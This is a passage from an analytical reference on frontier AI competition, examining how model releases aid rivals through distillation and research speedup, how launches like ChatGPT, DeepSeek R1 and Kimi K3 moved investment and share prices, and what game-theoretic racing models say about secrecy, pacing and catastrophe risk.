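times as fast as it would without AI. If w is 50% and the leader's new model makes that half five times as fast, research runs 1.67 times as fast overall. If the leader withholds the model and the rival's next-best choice makes the same half four times as fast, research runs 1.60 times as fast. A year's work then takes about two weeks longer.

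The leader's model helps the rival more as AI takes over more of the work. If w is 95% and the other figures stay the same, the rival's research runs 4.17 times as fast with the leader's model and 3.48 times as fast without it. Work that takes a year with the model would take almost two and a half months longer without it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a release could give rivals little research help today and a lot in a few years.

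Lifland's projections for waiting periods suggest the same. By his median estimate, a company that always waited 14 days before using its new models for AI research would fully automate that research about two weeks later than it would without the wait, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

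These projections are about companies that can't use their own latest models, so they don't directly measure what a rival loses when another company holds back a release. A rival with a nearly equal model of its own should lose less. Still, the projections suggest that getting a better AI research assistant late can set a company back by more than the length of the wait, because each generation of models helps build the next.

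Access through an API can also ease a rival's chip shortage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A Chinese company that gets access to an American model through an intermediary is in effect using AI researchers that run on American chips, though it still has to run its experiments on its own chips.

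### Limits on research use

Anthropic tries to keep rivals from using its public models for frontier research, but this is hard to enforce without seeing inside a customer's business. An engineer who asks for help with a slow training program might be working on a rival frontier model or on a small model that reads hospital scans, and the two requests may look the same. A rival can also split its work into many requests that each look innocent.

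Limits on a company's own research are easier to check, because auditors can see what its staff are doing. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is much stricter. It would let American companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some trial and error.

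Such a rule would make public release more useful to foreign rivals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which the group welcomes because it would help society respond. But a foreign company outside the rule could then use a new model for research months before its developer could. This head start would disappear only if the public version refused such work, as Patel has proposed for the similar rule he favours, and if the refusals withstood determined attempts to bypass them.

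### How far behind rivals are

These routes and distillation all affect how far ahead the leader is. Published estimates of that lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Comparison | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Chinese models and the US frontier | An index combining many benchmarks | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Chinese and US models | Other groups' estimates | At least several months |
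| Amodei, November 2026 | US frontier companies | His own statement | Rarely more than a few months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and US models | His own statement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI's figure is an average over a range of 4 to 14 months. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei did not say what measure he used for either of his figures. He used them to show how much a six-week delay would hurt Anthropic, so he had some reason to stress how close its competitors were.

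Zhang and colleagues measure capability on a scale built from benchmark scores, where one unit is a standard deviation across the models on sale. On this scale, the gap between open-weight and closed models fell from 0.76 to 0.39. Their other results allow a rough conversion from standard deviations to time. A frontier model's share of the marketplace's revenue falls by about 0.070 log points, or 7%, a week, and they estimate that demand for a model changes by 2.74 log points for each standard deviation of capability. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that competing models improve by about 0.026 standard deviations a week, or 0.11 a month.

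At that pace, the open-weight gap shrank from about seven months to three and a half. The conversion is crude, partly because it applies one average pace to the whole period. If the field was moving more slowly at the start, the earlier gap was longer than seven months and has shrunk by more.

Most comparisons also have to use public release dates, which can make the lead look too short. Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 seven weeks after Anthropic released it. But Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview, which was at least as capable overall, since 24 February, more than 20 weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, so the true lag was probably between seven and 20 weeks, or a little longer. If a company starts withholding its best models, rivals may appear to outsiders to be catching up even though its lead hasn't changed.

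### Gan's catch-up model

A lag doesn't show how much of the follower's progress came from the leader. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that share by asking how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that had relied entirely on its own research, and kept the same pace, would close a six-month gap in six months. If it would need longer, some of its earlier speed must have come from the leader, whose help fades as the follower has less left to learn from it.

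Gan calls this help diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Let G be the gap in capability, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at a speed of

a + δG.

If it has been keeping pace with the leader at a gap of G0, its lag in months is

L = G0 / (a + δG0).

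Once the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG0 / a.

Here u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing T by L removes the size of the gap and leaves

T / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Gan uses a lag (L) of six months and a catch-up time (T) of 12 months, so T/L is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion therefore contributes about 3.9 times as much to the follower's progress as the follower's own research does, or about 80% of the total.

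The table follows the gap in this constant-speed version, starting from 100 units.

| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Progress a month from diffusion | Progress a month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, then slows because it has little left to learn from the leader.

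In Gan's main calibration, research speeds up as computing grows and AI becomes better at helping with it. This includes the follower's own research, so the follower needs less diffusion to catch up in the same 12 months. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

### How far to trust the 80%

Gan did not measure diffusion. The lag and the catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, which developed its proposals in less than a week and called them tentative. No leading AI developer has halted long enough for anyone to observe a catch-up time.

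The result depends heavily on that judgement. With the same six-month lag, diffusion's share would fall to 58% if catching up took nine months instead of 12, and to about 27% if it took seven. If it took 18 months, the share would be 94%. Gan reports a similar range for different lags, from 58% for a lag of eight months to 94% for a lag of four.

Estimates of computing suggest that 81% may be too high a share of China's progress to attribute to diffusion. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing. The main calibration has the follower doing research 13% as fast as the leader, which corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's computing. Parrack's ratio of nine to one would give China about 11%, enough to do research a third as fast. Interpolating between the cases that Gan calculated, a follower at that speed would get a little over half of its progress from diffusion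 and catch up in eight or nine months.

This comparison has problems too, because Parrack's figure covers whole countries, while a single developer, Chinese or American, has only part of its country's chips. But even half would mean that followers get a great deal from the leader.

Public releases are only part of the reason competitors catch up. Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them, companies publish papers, and spies or hackers may steal algorithms or entire models. The AI Futures Project expects slower progress at the American frontier to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Withholding a model from the public would reduce distillation but not theft, and it might even give rivals more reason to steal.

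Gan's equations also treat all the leader's capabilities alike, whether or not the public can use them, so they can't show what release contributes. The next table, which is this reference's own illustration, applies different assumed shares to the constant-speed version.

| Share of diffusion that depends on public release | Eventual lag behind a leader that keeps going, without releases | Time to catch up if the leader halts at the original gap, without releases |
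|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 6.7 months | 12.6 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 13.8 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 16.3 months |

The longer lags would take years to develop fully. A year after releases stopped, the lag would be 7.4 months in the 25% case and 9.3 months in the 50% case. The effect would also be smaller than the table shows if research keeps speeding up. In Gan's main calibration, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, not 16.3.

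Followers would also respond if releases stopped. Gan's model holds their research spending fixed, but a company that can learn less from its competitors has more reason to hire researchers and buy chips. However, some of what Gan counts as the follower's own research may depend on knowing which problems others have solved, and that part would slow down without releases.

If the danger begins when the follower has the capability, we can use these lags in the earlier formula for the break-even loss of time. Suppose again that society would have 24 months to prepare without releases. If releases bring the follower's arrival forward by two months, as they eventually would in the 25% case, they must speed up preparation by about 9% to break even. If they bring it forward by six months, as in the 50% case, they must speed up preparation by a third.

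## What releases tell investors

Distillation and replication help a follower get more out of the chips and researchers it already has. A release can also help it raise money for more of both. If millions of people start using a new model, investors learn that such products sell, and some will fund a competitor.

### From a launch to a data centre

A launch can show investors how many people want a product, how cheaply a company can make one, or whether anyone can make one at all. The launch of ChatGPT mainly showed demand, since the underlying technology had already been on sale for some time. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and about 100 million within two months.

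Investors who expect higher profits may then put money into the company that released the model, its rivals, or suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. This money takes time to become computing power, because suppliers have to make the chips and customers have to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. The estimate rises to 400,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.7 million for the end of 2025.

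Spending counts as racing only when a company does it for fear of a rival. If Microsoft adds servers because customers are waiting for them, the spending increases total effort in the field but isn't racing. Meta came closer to racing in late 2025, when it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised its AI division "industry-leading levels of compute" to help it catch up. Company accounts don't separate spending by these two motives, and a company can later train a model in a data centre it built for customers.

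Much of the money also goes to work outside the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Part of their share went to answering customers' requests. The rest of the world's capacity went to uses such as selecting social media posts to show people and running less advanced models.

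Competition still gives developers a strong reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model quickly loses revenue share on OpenRouter, and that four fifths of the loss goes to rivals' newer models. They nevertheless conclude that developers invest too little, because customers gain more from better models than developers take from one another. But this calculation leaves out the harm from reaching dangerous capabilities sooner, which is the main reason to worry about racing.

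### Investment before and after ChatGPT

Total private investment in AI doesn't show an immediate boom. The figures below, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies worldwide.

| Year | Private investment in AI | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | +97% |
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −8% |
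| 2024 | $151.5 billion | +45% |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | +128% |

Investment fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. It had already fallen in 2022, when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4% and technology shares lost about a third of their value. Start-ups of every kind found it harder to raise money. ChatGPT may well have prevented a larger fall in 2023, but the totals can't show whether it did.

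The later increase was concentrated in generative AI, the kind ChatGPT had made popular, which produces text, images and other content. Companies developing it raised $170.9 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Much of that money went to a few companies, including OpenAI, which raised $40 billion in one round.

Companies had also planned some of the spending before ChatGPT launched. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but the two companies had been negotiating since the previous autumn. In October 2022, Meta told investors that it would spend $34 billion to $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, with AI accounting for nearly all of the increase. It lowered that estimate two months after the launch.

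Data-centre spending had been growing quickly for years before ChatGPT. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their capital spending from $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025, according to the chart publisher Voronoi. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the total for the first four at $31 billion a decade ago, which implies growth of roughly 25% to 30% a year up to 2022. At that rate, the five companies would have spent about $320 billion to $360 billion in 2025, around $90 billion to $130 billion less than they did.

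The excess is much larger in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four companies now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year, whereas the old trend would give about $400 billion to $460 billion for all five. These calculations are rough, and higher interest rates might have slowed the old trend. ChatGPT did not cause the whole excess, because later products gave companies new reasons to build. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

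Computing capacity responded sooner than private funding did. Epoch AI found that the capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. It links the surge to ChatGPT and GPT-4. But Nvidia was also starting to sell the H100 in large numbers, and a much faster chip would have increased the added capacity even if orders had stayed the same.

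### What share prices show about ChatGPT

An event study compares share prices just before and after a launch to try to separate its effect from slower trends. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find which American companies gained value when ChatGPT came out.

Researchers had a language model classify 19,265 work tasks by whether tools like ChatGPT could help people do them more efficiently. They then used public profiles of companies' employees to estimate how much of each company's work was exposed to the technology. They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed.

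After adjustment for market movements, this portfolio gained 0.44% a day between 30 November and 14 December 2022, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days.

Comparing two groups of companies is useful because a rise in the whole market lifts both. American stocks rose on the day ChatGPT launched, for example, but mainly because the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, suggested that the central bank might soon raise interest rates by smaller steps. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose more than 3% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose 4.4%, according to Axios' *Stocks rally on Powell rate remarks* (2022).

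The comparison removes the effect of interest rates only if both groups respond to them equally. Companies with many office workers might respond more strongly, for instance because investors expect more of their profits to come far in the future. When Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for five standard sources of risk, including company size and share price relative to the company's assets, the daily gain fell to 0.35%. It was 0.38% when they also excluded the technology sector.

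The groups did not differ significantly just before or after the two weeks. That makes a long-running trend an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out interest rates completely, because those two weeks began with Powell's speech and ended on the day the Federal Reserve announced its next rate increase.

Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, suggested using a country without ChatGPT as a comparison. That would help if the gains came from people using the product, but it would help less in showing what investors learned, because they could read about ChatGPT wherever they lived.

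The main result also provides little evidence about who could pay to develop new models. If shares in an accountancy firm rise because ChatGPT could do some of its staff's work, the firm's owners become richer, but no AI developer receives any money. The result matters for development mainly because it suggests that investors expected businesses to profit from using AI.

A secondary result from Eisfeldt and colleagues is closer to the question. They tried four measures of whether a company sold AI products or built AI into what it sold, and three predicted gains in the same two weeks. Nvidia's shares more than doubled between January and September 2023, but too much else happened in those months to credit ChatGPT with the whole rise.

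Eisfeldt and colleagues could not repeat the study for GPT-4, because stock prices respond to surprises and investors knew about the model well before its release. A company that releases a somewhat better model every few months, as iterative deployment recommends, will usually surprise investors less than OpenAI did with ChatGPT. But a model from a company they had underestimated can still surprise them.

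### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, surprised investors in this way. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how share prices moved around the two releases. The table gives some of his figures.

| Index or company | Around R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Around K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
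| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned from R1 about the cost of AI and from K3 about how many companies could supply it.

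R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science questions. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. It put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, while estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, but investors who believed them in January had reason to think that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and Nvidia had the most to lose from a drop in demand.

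Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3. That undercut its closest American competitors, but by much less than R1 had. A full set of benchmark tests cost 29% less to run on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 generated text at about half the speed. These figures gave investors no reason to think the industry had overestimated its need for chips.

K3 was worse news for companies selling similar models. Before K3, Zhipu had the best open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only one that accepted images and video. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares fell by less than 1.5%.

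Taboga calls these returns descriptive because he did not try to separate the releases' effect from that of other news. Companies were publishing their quarterly results in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chipmakers more generally, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the falls smaller or larger, so he doesn't treat them even as upper limits on the releases' effect.

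Taboga's choice of dates is another problem, because he took them from market commentary, and commentators naturally write about days when prices moved. Investors barely reacted when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Most of the fall came a week later, after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated.

The differences between companies are more informative than the fall in the whole market. The conflict with Iran might explain a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500, but it doesn't easily explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value and Alibaba almost none. News about a direct competitor explains that better, though Taboga presents this as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

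### Falling shares and rising spending

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose after R1's release, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as Taboga points out. If R1 had instead led companies to buy fewer chips, its release might have slowed the field down. OpenAI raised its $40 billion two months after Nvidia's shares fell, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025.

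A share price reflects how much profit investors expect over many years. If they expected Nvidia's sales to double and now expect them to grow by 50%, the price falls even though they still expect growth. The fall in January therefore didn't mean that spending on chips would decline.

Cheaper AI can also increase the demand for chips. Suppose a new method lets a company do each task with a tenth of the chips and charge a tenth of the price. The company will need 20% fewer chips if customers then use the product eight times as much, but 20% more if they use it 12 times as much.

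Use did grow quickly after R1. Compared with January 2025, OpenRouter's customers used about 14 times as many tokens a week in January 2026 and more than 100 times as many by July. Use of the leading American companies' closed models grew almost fortyfold over those 18 months, even as their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter attracts developers who readily switch models, so its growth may overstate that of the whole market. Better models also increased use, as did AI agents that need many tokens for each task.

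Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large technology companies grew by about 72% a year from spring 2023 to the end of 2025, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 78%. Such steady growth makes a large change in either direction after R1 unlikely, though we can't observe how much companies would have spent if DeepSeek had not released it.

K3 did not reduce planned spending much either. In July 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion that year, and by October the upper figure had fallen by only $5 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its forecast because suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta raised the lower end of its range.

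A launch can still make it harder for particular rivals to raise money. After a 35.1% fall in its share price, Zhipu would have to sell about 54% more shares to raise the same amount. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $30 billion. It had paused new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity, so it could use the money. If investors simply move money from Zhipu to Moonshot, Moonshot's work speeds up while Zhipu's slows down, and total effort changes little.

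ChatGPT seems to have had a different effect, because it convinced investors that the whole market was larger than they had thought. A release that attracts new money to the field can speed up several developers at once.

### The overhang argument

Even if ChatGPT brought a great deal of investment forward, the earlier spending might have made later progress less sudden. This argument is associated with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. The premise is that companies could build much stronger models than they do if they spent more. This unused capacity is called an overhang. If investors ignore AI for years and then notice its value all at once, they can use up the overhang very quickly and capabilities jump, whereas earlier investment makes the increase more gradual.

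In the invented example below, companies currently spend 10 units a year on AI and could spend at most 1,000. Dangerous capabilities arrive when they spend about 800 a year. With an early release, spending triples each year. Without one, spending grows by 50% a year until investors notice what AI can do after year 3, and then grows fivefold each year.

| Year | Spending after an early release | Spending if investors notice later |
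|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 | 23 |
| 3 | 270 | 34 |
| 4 | 810 | 169 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 844 |

The early release brings the danger forward from year 5 to year 4, but spending grows only ninefold in the two years before it, compared with 25-fold if investors notice later. Society has a year less to prepare but gets more experience with models nearly as strong as the dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people learn from those models, and the rest of the case for iterative deployment is subject to the same uncertainty.

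The argument also assumes that the limit stays the same. But chipmakers respond to early orders by building more factories, and energy companies by building more power plants. If the early release in the example raised the limit from 1,000 units to 3,000, spending could keep tripling for another year. The investment would then make the danger arrive earlier without ending growth any sooner.

By 2026, companies had used up much of the financial slack they had before ChatGPT. S&P Global (2026) reports that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital spending, a record. The ratio has fallen since, partly because of AI. Epoch AI estimated that the five large technology companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter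 of 2026.

They could still borrow or sell new shares, and all five remain profitable. But they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate for long. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it then doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2029.

The leading developers have more room to grow by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they somehow obtained all of it at once, their capacity would grow five- to sevenfold. OpenAI's capacity has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace the jump would equal only about 14 to 16 months of ordinary growth.

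These figures support part of the overhang argument. Companies had cash in 2021 that could have paid for a very rapid expansion later, and they have now spent much of it. Another launch can't make progress smoother by using up the same cash again, so the argument is a better defence of releasing ChatGPT in 2022 than of releasing a new frontier model now.

The chips that companies have bought since then could also cause a jump in AI capabilities. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train or run models, developers could apply it to these chips immediately. The same discovery would have a smaller initial effect if there were fewer chips. This risk grows as AI does more of the research, because the same chips can run the AI researchers and then the models they design.

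Whether the early investment was worthwhile also depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will run out of chips they can take from other uses. Their computing power would then grow more slowly unless AI greatly accelerated the economy. If dangerous capabilities arrive after that slowdown, progress toward them may be more gradual, as expected under the overhang argument. If they arrive sooner, the investment that followed ChatGPT will have reduced the time society had to prepare, with little benefit.

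## What models of competition say about release and secrecy

The knowledge and money that follow a release change what a rival can do. A release also shows the rival how far ahead the leader is, which may change what the rival chooses to do. A company that finds itself just behind may cut back on safety testing to win, and the leader may do the same to stay ahead. But companies that can see one another's progress may find it easier to hold back together. Mathematical models of competition predict either outcome, depending on a few assumptions.

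### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

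A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

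s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

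s = Δ / e.

With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. The table applies the formulas for all these cases to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If everyone knows everything |
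|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. Most of the increase in risk is between the first column, where teams are completely ignorant, and the other two. They thought complete ignorance was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that test every new model are no longer completely ignorant. By withholding a model, a company can at most move the field from the last column to the middle one, which lowers the risk of disaster in two rows, raises it in one and leaves it unchanged in the fourth.

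Secrecy can raise or lower the risk of disaster because the dangerous situations differ depending on whether capabilities are private or public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. If capability matters a great deal, all the teams are weak less often than the top two are close, so secrecy is safer. If capability matters less and the teams are not very hostile, secrecy can be more dangerous.

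Capabilities are fixed in this model, so competitors can't learn how to build anything from each other. Its results cover how willing competitors are to take risks, but not how much a release helps rivals.

### Openness and the option of pausing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) takes that help into account. Bostrom uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ in little apart from computing power and data, so the last stage of the race is more closely contested.

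Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He worried more about the leader losing its lead. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test a way of controlling an AI that otherwise works. A developer that is a year ahead can take that time, but one that is a month ahead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it to do so. Similarly, if safety measures make an AI slower, a developer with a long lead might accept a large loss of speed for a while, but one in a close race could not. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

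He also thought openness would help safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers already tend to share their work. But he thought openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and thought it would be good to let outsiders supervise a developer's plans.

Companies that offer a model through an app or a paid API do not publish its code or algorithms, so Bostrom's argument applies fully only to the most open releases. It applies to apps and APIs to the extent that rivals can distil the models or work out how they were made.

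### How secrecy can undermine restraint

Companies in a real race can respond to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the stronger company's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Unless that happens, a company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate β.

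If both companies advance at speed g, safety keeps up and there is no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this "pacing". Whether it can last depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise as λ, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does.

| Risk from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
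| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both companies in all circumstances |

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a company keeps to the slower speed partly because its rival would start racing if it didn't. That threat works only if the rival can see what the company is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each company keeps a new model hidden for a time L before deploying it. A company that speeds up can then race unnoticed for L and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but can't exceed full speed, so the lead remains. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable. In the middle range of risk, as long as the risk stays below (1 − g)α however far capability gets ahead, pacing survives only if L is below a certain limit.

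Under the formula, this limit rises with the danger, λ. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a risk that stays constant once capability is ahead of safety, the limit is 0.09 units of time at λ = 0.6 and 0.61 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, pacing survives any delay. Pacing can therefore survive more secrecy when companies fear the race more.

Companies have ways to reveal hidden progress other than a public release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators, such as METR's, who work inside a company and report what its unreleased models can do. Rivals would then learn how capable a model is without getting its outputs. But evaluators need enough freedom to publish what they find, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show that a company may not grant it.

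### Why the conclusions differ

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. A leader that learns a rival is close can use that information only to take more risk. In the 2026 model, a company can make its restraint depend on its rival's, which requires knowing what the rival is doing. Armstrong and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

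The result about hidden models also assumes that both companies are already pacing when the game begins. It remains an equilibrium for both to race, however short the delay before deployment. So if companies are already racing, more information about their rivals doesn't give them a reason to stop, and it may encourage the leader to take more risks. Frontier companies are not pacing in this sense today. Showing rivals a new capability is therefore easier to justify as part of an agreement to slow down than without one.

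Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model creates no risk until the company deploys it. If internal use is dangerous, as Lifland argues, a long delay is worse than their analysis implies.

### Gan's racing model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three companies to estimate how much competition speeds them up during what he calls the takeoff period. This period begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Finishing the period early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three.

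Gan compared this race with a common rule that gives every company the same research share and maximises their combined value.

| Case | Share of computing spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No common rule, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
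| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The model produced the 69 months, but the figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition so that they would choose to spend that much.

To see where the gap comes from, consider a company deciding whether to take one more month. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). The delay lowers H because safety research gets more time. A racing company accepts the delay only if H falls by at least

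N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on a company's odds of winning the prize, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 0.083. At the racing level of danger, a cut of that size would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The first term is only 0.0075. It is three times the discount rate because a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost of its delay but removes only its own third of the industry's danger. The other 0.075 comes from competition for the prize. Under a common rule everyone slows down together and nobody loses ground, so a fall of 0.0025 in H is enough.

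The best common rule calls for almost no research at first because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a great deal of research. His measure of value leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which would favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else, which would favour going slower. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that probability is 75% at full speed, but by only 21 points if it is 25%. The model supports the claim that competition makes companies go faster than they would jointly choose, but it doesn't forecast how much faster.

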